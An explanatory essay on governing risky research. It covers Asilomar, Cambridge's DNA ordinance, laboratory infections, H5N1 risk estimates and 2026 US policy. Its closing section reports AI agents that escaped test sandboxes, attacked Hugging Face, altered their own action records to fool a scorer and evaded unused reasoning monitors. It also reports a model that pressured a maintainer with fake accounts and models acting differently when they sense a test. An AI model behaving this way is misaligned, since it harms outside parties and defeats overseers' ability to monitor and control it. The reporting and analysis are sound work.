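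That sounds like almost perfect safety, but bacterial cultures contain enormous numbers of cells. A dense culture of *E. coli* has roughly a billion in each millilitre. If someone spilled one millilitre of a strain that only just met the limit, the expected number of escapes would be:

*1,000,000,000 cells × 1/100,000,000 = 10*

If an entire ten-litre culture escaped, the expected number of survivors would be 100,000. Most would probably die soon afterwards if they were as feeble as the other cells. The danger would come from a cell that survived because a mutation had repaired its weakness, since its descendants could also survive. A safety cabinet and filters that let through only a thousandth of the spilled millilitre would reduce the expected number of survivors from 10 to 0.01. Weakened strains and physical barriers could therefore partly replace each other, and a better-tested weak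 strain could justify a less elaborate laboratory.

The calculation says nothing about whether an escaped cell would hurt anyone. In 1976 nobody could put a reliable number on that.

### The citizens of Cambridge

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting the university for years over parking and land. Time reported his warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

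Vellucci also asked more sensible questions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how Vellucci pressed the dean of Harvard's school of public health, who lived in nearby Brookline, on how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean said he would sympathise with Vellucci's position. Vellucci also asked whether a P4 laboratory would be safer in an unpopulated area. Scheffler argues that the hearings turned a question of national science policy into one of local public health, over which American cities had long had legal powers.

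The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on work at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the pause, which lasted about seven months in all.

The council also set up a citizens' advisory board. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk, a physician and Sheldon Krimsky, a social scientist who became a historian of the dispute. None of them had done biological research. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. It unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. This is good evidence that lay people do not simply ban whatever they do not understand.

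The council made these proposals law in February 1977. Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed, and he then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* went further than NIH's rules by banning P4 work, making safety training compulsory and creating a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Time described the standards as only slightly stricter than the national ones. But David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had signed the Berg letter and helped run Asilomar, objected. He wrote to his university, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the city forbade experiments that he wanted to do and that NIH allowed.

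Unlike the NIH guidelines, a city ordinance could cover companies as well as universities. Cambridge accidentally repealed its rules in 1978 when it passed another ordinance. The biotechnology company Biogen pointed this out in 1980, when it asked to open a laboratory there, and helped the city write new rules. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring, but not an annual review that might shut down an expensive plant. Residents worried about leaks from wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, and Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before putting it down the drain.

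In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president took water samples from nearby sewers. Cambridge still let the company expand, partly because the city needed jobs and taxes, and even Vellucci changed his mind.

Scheffler uses these events to argue that local rules helped the industry. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to settle in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected. It later moved to Cambridge, where it knew what the city would require. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations on recombinant DNA. This history suggests that companies may put up with strict rules if the rules are predictable. It does not show that strict rules attract companies by themselves, because Cambridge's proximity to Harvard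 and MIT was a large part of its appeal.

### Why Congress passed no law

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy and "making it in private", as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts. He sponsored a bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories. The commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

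By then, many of the scientists who had first raised the alarm had changed their minds. They lobbied against the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill, as Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. They also feared that a federal law might leave states and cities free to go further. Harvard, tired of its dispute with Cambridge, wanted Congress to control the standards, but members disagreed about how far to override local rules. Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the issue for a House committee, wrote of a "legislative morass" in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. He argued there for a simpler two-year bill that would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private companies, but Congress did not pass that bill either.

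Supporters of a law could point to one breach of the rules. In 1977 it came out that researchers in San Francisco had used a biological component that NIH had not certified and had failed to record it in the official logbook (*The Harvard Crimson's Gene Envy*, 1977). Yi connects the breach to a commercial race to clone the insulin gene. The breach was a good reason to doubt self-governance, but it injured nobody, so supporters of the bills had to argue from a possible disaster while leading experts were saying that one was increasingly unlikely.

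### Relaxing the rules

Some of the reassuring evidence came before the rules. Anderson and another British scientist had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that K-12 was at no serious risk of becoming a dangerous gut germ. Biologists also learned that animal genes work differently from bacterial ones, so a bacterium that copied an animal gene often could not use it.

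NIH did not substantially relax the requirements until the end of 1978. By 1994 the guidelines listed work with E. coli K-12 among their exemptions (Federal Register, 1994). Radiation limits had mostly become stricter as evidence accumulated, whereas these rules became looser. The Asilomar statement had allowed for changes in either direction. Because NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress, they were easier to relax than a law would have been.

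The delay still had costs. Scientists had to build special laboratories or travel to ones that already existed, and some useful experiments had to wait. Berg was asked in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*

### Foresight or self-protection?

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call Asilomar "a remarkable success story". They accept that the scientists greatly overstated the danger, but praise them for being cautious while the risks were uncertain and for loosening the rules as they learned more. They note that private companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. In their view, the result was many new medicines and crops.

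Critics think the scientists were also protecting their control over the field. Berg himself later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as quoted in *Trust in Science*. They treated the issue as a technical question of containment, which made them the obvious people to answer it and left out questions about who would profit and what people should be allowed to engineer. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed.

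These accounts are compatible. The signatories gave up experiments they wanted to do, and Mertz gave up the chance to be the first to clone a gene, so their concern was probably sincere. But people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer to be the ones who deal with it. The critics' strongest point is that infection specialists and the public were missing from the discussion. The specialists might have calmed the scientists sooner, and Cambridge later showed that ordinary residents could reach a moderate decision.

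Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by what happened afterwards. The absence of a disaster does not prove that the precautions worked, since the organisms were probably harmless anyway, or that they were foolish, since nobody knew this in 1974. The case shows that scientists can accept outside rules before any accident has happened. It is less clear that they would if the pause had to last for years or if their competitors refused to join.

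### The 2025 anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The group was much broader than the 1975 meeting because it included social scientists, artists and people from campaign organisations, but one participant complained on GMWatch that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology.

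Participants did not agree on one verdict about 1975. The meeting mainly produced 27 "entreaties", or published appeals, on subjects including synthetic cells and combining AI with biology. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, each entreaty needed the names of at least 30 participants. That is about a tenth of those who attended, so an entreaty could be published without the support of the rest.

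Members of the Global Young Academy, an organisation of early-career researchers, recalled that many people had praised the first Asilomar meeting as responsible self-regulation, while others thought it had excluded the public (*GYA Executive Committee members revisit the “Spirit of Asilomar”*). In an open statement during the new conference, civil society groups and academics challenged its democratic legitimacy and said that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves (reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

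## Enhanced pathogens, 2011 to 2026

Nobody has traced an epidemic to an organism made under the recombinant DNA rules. But the unmodified SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. These workers all fell ill after the 2003 epidemic, which killed 774 people, had ended.

The patients in Singapore and Taiwan infected nobody else. In Beijing, a 26-year-old researcher who had spent two weeks at the National Institute of Virology developed symptoms on 25 March 2004. According to Parry's *Chinese authorities on alert as SARS breaks out again* (2004), she infected her mother and a 20-year-old hospital nurse, and doctors suspected that the nurse had infected her own parents, an aunt and a fellow patient. The researcher's mother, who had been looking after her, died on 19 April, ten days before tests confirmed that she had SARS (CIDRAP's *China confirms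 SARS in deceased woman* (2004)). A second researcher at the institute fell ill, and Chinese officials eventually counted 11 cases.

Neither researcher was known to have done experiments with the live virus, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. As in Janet Parker's case in Birmingham, investigators traced the infections to a building but could not establish how they happened. WHO found no single source or mistake, and told laboratories everywhere to review their procedures (*China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain*, 2004). China issued national regulations on laboratory safety that November.

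### The ferret experiments

The next dispute was about viruses that researchers had deliberately altered. H5N1 is a bird flu that sometimes infects people who have been close to birds. It had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu studies. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start spreading between people, and which genetic changes might be early signs of it.

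Gain-of-function research covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it is harmless. The disputed experiments are those that make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the term came out of policy arguments and is not strictly scientific.

Fouchier announced that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its chairman, Paul Keim, said he could not think of another pathogen "as scary as this one". Other scientists answered that health officials in countries with H5N1 needed the details to look for the same changes in wild viruses.

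The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. By then Fouchier was stressing that his virus spread less easily than seasonal flu, and that no ferret had died after catching it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said he had not heard the comparison with seasonal flu before. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

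In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of work, but it lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA had stopped some experiments before anyone did them, whereas the flu researchers paused after the two most controversial viruses had already been made.

In March 2012 the United States introduced reviews of federally funded research that could make certain agents more lethal or transmissible, with the option of classifying the work or ending its funding (Federation of American Scientists (2012)). In February 2013 it added rules for scientists seeking federal money to work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Although the experiments had hurt nobody, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink (2013)) calls the 2013 rules a direct response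 to the controversy over them.

### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents in unrelated work brought a stricter response. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, admitted its staff had sent out anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead. They had also sent another laboratory a flu sample without realising it contained H5N1, though nobody fell ill from either mistake.

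In October the White House paused new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or the related disease MERS more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to stop such research voluntarily. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Testing of natural viruses could continue unless it was likely to strengthen the viruses.

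Although none of the CDC's mistakes involved an enhanced virus, they mattered because supporters of the ferret experiments relied on the skill of high-containment laboratories, and the CDC's were supposed to be among the best.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

During the pause, two American specialists in epidemics tried to put a number on the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered one laboratory working for one year on a deadly flu virus that could spread between people:

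*expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × world population × share of people infected × share of those infected who die*

For the first term, they used US records of work with dangerous agents. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In simple models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's people, and the population was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. For the death rate, they used a range from 1%, for a greatly weakened virus, to 60%, the rate in known human cases of H5N1.

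Multiplying the lowest values gives:

*0.002 × 0.05 × 7,000,000,000 × 0.24 × 0.01 = 1,680 deaths*

The highest values give:

*0.002 × 0.60 × 7,000,000,000 × 0.38 × 0.60 = about 1.9 million deaths*

Lipsitch and Inglesby published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. They wrote that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million figure looks like a slip, because their estimate of 2,000 expected deaths requires a pandemic that kills about 20 million.

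In nearly every laboratory-year, nobody outside the building would die. The estimate of expected deaths multiplies the yearly chance that a laboratory causes a pandemic, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 830, by the very large number of people a pandemic could kill. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1% and 11%. The range in expected deaths is wide mostly because the death rate varies by a factor of 60, and nobody can know it before a new virus infects people.

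A second set of records gave a higher figure. Staff at one NIH institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work by one person. With the other inputs unchanged, this rate implies between 8,400 and 9.6 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby presented their estimate as an illustration that others should challenge. They accepted that better laboratories and vaccinated staff would lower the risk, and that a virus able to spread between ferrets might not spread between people. They also said the true figure might be higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at other safety levels, which made the infection rate at level 3 look too low, and because some countries had weaker standards than the United States.

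### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, reached a very different estimate for his own laboratory. He pointed out that none of the infections in the US records involved a virus. Over seven years, about 10,000 people a year had access to the agents, so he put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per person per year.

He then divided this by ten, because his staff handled the virus in airtight cabinets, worked with animals in pairs and had long training. Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections, and prompt antiviral treatment about 80%, so he multiplied by 0.35 and then by 0.2. That left a risk of about 1 in 10 million per person per year, or one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers.

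He cut his estimate of the chance of onward spread even more. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and by 100 again because a quarantined worker would meet at most one person, a partner at home, instead of about a hundred. He then halved it because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people. He concluded that an infection would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years.

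| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times |
| Chance that an infected worker starts wider spread | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Chance of both in a laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million times |

The largest disagreement is therefore about what happens after a worker catches the virus. Fouchier's figure depends on somebody noticing the exposure, because a worker who seems well gets neither antiviral drugs nor quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed and these cases spread as freely as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the overall chance of onward spread would be at least 0.25% to 3%, even after halving for the ferret virus. That is about a thousand times Fouchier's estimate. Vaccination might lower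 the chance somewhat, but not nearly enough to bring it down to his figure.

One in ten is a modest assumption. The Beijing researcher had infected her mother and a nurse before anyone knew that SARS had escaped. Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer to Fouchier, *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), quotes a review which found that most laboratory infections had no identified cause. It also points to the accidents at the CDC, where a further mix-up in December 2014 may have exposed a technician to Ebola. In each accident, staff had moved dangerous material to another laboratory because they believed it was safe. Airtight cabinets in Rotterdam would not protect someone elsewhere who opened a tube they wrongly believed was safe.

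They also objected to several individual factors. They thought drugs and vaccination might make a patient five to eight times less infectious, but not a hundred times. The original infection rate already included many vaccinated workers, so reducing it again for vaccination counted the benefit twice. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also does not show that the chance is lower than 1 in 2,044 a year. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, close to their starting figure.

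Fouchier was right that an average across many kinds of laboratory is a poor guide to the risk at one with unusually good equipment. He also had a point about the death rate, since doctors can miss mild cases of H5N1, though Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the evidence for large numbers of mild cases was poor. But his final figure is not a believable estimate of the real risk, because it assumes that the safeguards never fail together and that he has thought of every way the virus could escape. The remaining danger was a mistake in the reasoning, as it was with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, and the chance of such a mistake is much larger than 1 in 33 billion.

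The use of ferrets complicated both sides' arguments. If Fouchier's virus was adapted to ferrets and would spread poorly among people, it was safer, but it was also a worse guide to which wild viruses might start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of viruses made this way were dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, still very high, but health officials who relied on the experiments would be focusing on the wrong virus three times out of four.

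Later in 2015, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues compared 240 estimates of how flu spreads in ferrets and people in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*. The ferret results explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in people. This makes it hard to dismiss a virus that spreads among ferrets as harmless to people, but a third of the variation remains unexplained.

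Better data would narrow the disagreement, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single US database collects reports of laboratory accidents and that institutions keep some records private.

### COVID-19 and the rules of 2017 to 2025

The government ended the funding pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for reviewing projects before funding them. The framework applied to research likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Klotz and Koblentz thought its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. No other federal agency set up its own review.

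COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, two years later. Nobody has established whether the virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory or research accident. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that an accident was likely. The Democratic minority said both explanations were still plausible.

Uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 changed policy. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the study, and critics disagreed. The viruses in the US-funded studies were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. But whatever started the pandemic, people could now see that officials had approved such work without the special review and without outsiders knowing.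 Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the dispute over the origin had sharpened the debate about laboratory safety.

Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would be strong evidence that such accidents happen more often than Fouchier thought, but a natural origin would not show that laboratories are safer than the other records suggest. Legislators could therefore reasonably tighten the rules without waiting for an answer, as long as they didn't count COVID-19 as a known laboratory accident when weighing the risk.

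In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would put more experiments through special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the policy to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. Marc Lipsitch, who had produced the 2014 estimate with Thomas Inglesby, gave the policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller).

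The policy was due to start in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered the government to replace it. Until the replacement was ready, agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, members of Congress had already introduced one bill to ban federal grants to institutions doing this kind of research and two to create an independent review board.

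Several of the new officials believed research had probably caused the pandemic, and supporters of strict rules expected them to act quickly. The order gave the White House 120 days to produce a replacement, which came more than ten months late. In September 2025, after the deadline had passed, Britschgi (2025) reported that the same supporters worried the administration was backing away from its promise.

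### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Earlier rules had relied partly on lists of pathogens. The new definition covers any biological agent and has two parts. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

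- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist drugs or other protection, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms the health system or serious damage to farming.

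A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes, if experts think the chance is more than trivial. The government may fund this work after a review has made sure that it will not cross into the banned category.

| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Lead scientist | State in writing, before applying for money, whether the project meets either definition |
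| Research institution | Confirm that it has checked every proposal and that the scientist's answer is correct; appoint an official to certify applications |
| Institution's review panel, with at least five experts | Assess the risks and benefits of "potential" projects with the scientist; check funded ones at least once a year |
| Funding agency | Check the answers and look for risky work that applicants have not declared |
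| Independent third-party review body | Recommend whether an agency should fund each "potential" project, normally within 90 days |

The review body serves the whole government. It must publish its members' names and an annual account of its recommendations. Each year it may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could audit none. The body is only loosely "third-party", because the funding agencies set it up, officials can sit on it, and the agencies make the final decision. But neither its members nor those of an institution's panel may have conflicts of interest. That rule would have kept Henry Bedson off the team that inspected his own department in 1975.

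A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's. New grants must also include a statement, referring to the False Claims Act, that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. Under that act, the government can sue for three times its losses when someone obtains its money by making false statements.

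The ban was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies had 90 days from 20 July to create the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply, although the policy also mentions 180 days for agency guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects NIH had flagged in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the review body were in place.

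The ban applies only as a condition of federal funding. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for such research in all its laboratories and report privately funded projects every year, but the policy doesn't forbid those projects. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing could count against it if it later seeks federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The policy says that stopping all research of the banned kind would require legislation.

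Unlike national laws, funding conditions can apply to research abroad wherever the money is spent. NIH helped to pay for Fouchier's research in Rotterdam, and the CDC inspected his laboratory every three years. The new policy also stops federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". Elsewhere abroad, the agency must judge whether local safety oversight is adequate. Washington still cannot impose these conditions on a foreign laboratory that uses its own funds, even though a virus that escaped from it could reach Americans.

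The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves one of the foreign entities of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are combining. If a scientist proposes to make an organism designed on a computer, the ordinary rules apply.

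### Preparing for the next pandemic

Microbiologists mainly object that the ban could leave the country less able to fight a natural outbreak. Their professional society, ASM (2026), objected to combining broad definitions with heavy penalties, and said the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research was ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead. Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a California hospital, argued that researchers must keep studying the most threatening pathogens to prevent infections (Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026)).

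Supporters of gain-of-function research say it may show which changes let an animal virus spread among people, which would help officials choose which vaccines to prepare. They say it may also show how viruses escape existing drugs, which would help chemists design drugs that work against whole families of viruses. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding changes there that the ferret experiments had identified.

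HHS replies that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The policy also allows a review within 30 days for research needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security. This answers the claim that the government has banned vaccine research, but not the complaint about vagueness. Vaccine makers often change which cells a virus grows in, which could count as one of the seven outcomes. Most of that work should pass because it could not cause a social disaster, but someone has to judge each case. The policy also prohibits all research that meets the full definition, although it states in a footnote that benefits should be weighed against harms. It does not specify whether a large enough benefit could allow an otherwise prohibited project to proceed.

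The penalties make this vagueness a bigger problem. A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise that a project has become dangerous, even without lying about it, so the safest course is to avoid any work that might count as dangerous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said that agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes them both.

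The preparedness argument for the most dangerous experiments depends on how much those experiments help. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics had come about once every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories enhancing flu viruses would add 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points to that chance. If pandemics started by laboratories were as deadly as natural ones, the research would have to cut the harm from natural ones by 3% to 36% to offset the added risk. Fouchier's estimate of the laboratory risk was so much lower that almost any benefit would offset it.

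It would also have to do better than other uses of the same money, such as work on vaccines that protect against many strains or faster ways to manufacture them. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought this was the right comparison because the alternatives carry little or no risk of starting a pandemic. Nobody has shown that the ferret experiments do better than these alternatives. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American that attempts to predict pandemics had never identified a dangerous strain in advance. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the changes that experts treated as a warning sign, so a surveillance team looking for that change might have given other viruses priority.

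## Frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, a safety test at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, meaning they planned and carried out long tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products and relied on isolated computers to keep the models off the internet. The isolation failed, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

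### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no part in the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published by OpenAI, added that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network but did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

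| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent using the internet without permission |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
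| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. He said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent on their part", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026).

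OpenAI already used a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had also seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious they were. Similarly, in 1978, WHO inspectors' doubts about Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory never reached the British authorities.

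OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident. It also invited METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). It gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

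METR and Redwood found that the agents had gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their solutions as honest. The first reports had said that the agents went there to steal the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they already had a way to produce the answers. The agents also altered records of their own actions to trick the scorer. OpenAI found that none of these efforts helped the agents, because its version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

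The investigation was useful, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company chose the dates, and Forlini notes that its own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from what people asked them to do.

There were other escapes that summer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta reported similar cases within days of the Hugging Face announcement. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered the takeover before the company did. Because developers mostly decide what to disclose, nobody knows how many other cases there have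 been.

Government testers also had an accident. In July the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

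The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well when they think a situation is real. In running the test, a public body meant to reduce such risks also exposed an outsider to one, so outside testers of dangerous models evidently need good containment of their own.

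### The calls for a slower pace

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" this research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

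They argued that society may need the option to slow down but does not have it, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, they did not announce that they were stopping any work.

Over the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company had also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, after the model reached a threshold that OpenAI associates with sophisticated, autonomous cyberattacks.

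The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* summarises a journalist's argument that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. It also quotes a Google DeepMind employee who had signed the July statement. The employee took the danger more seriously, but thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked.

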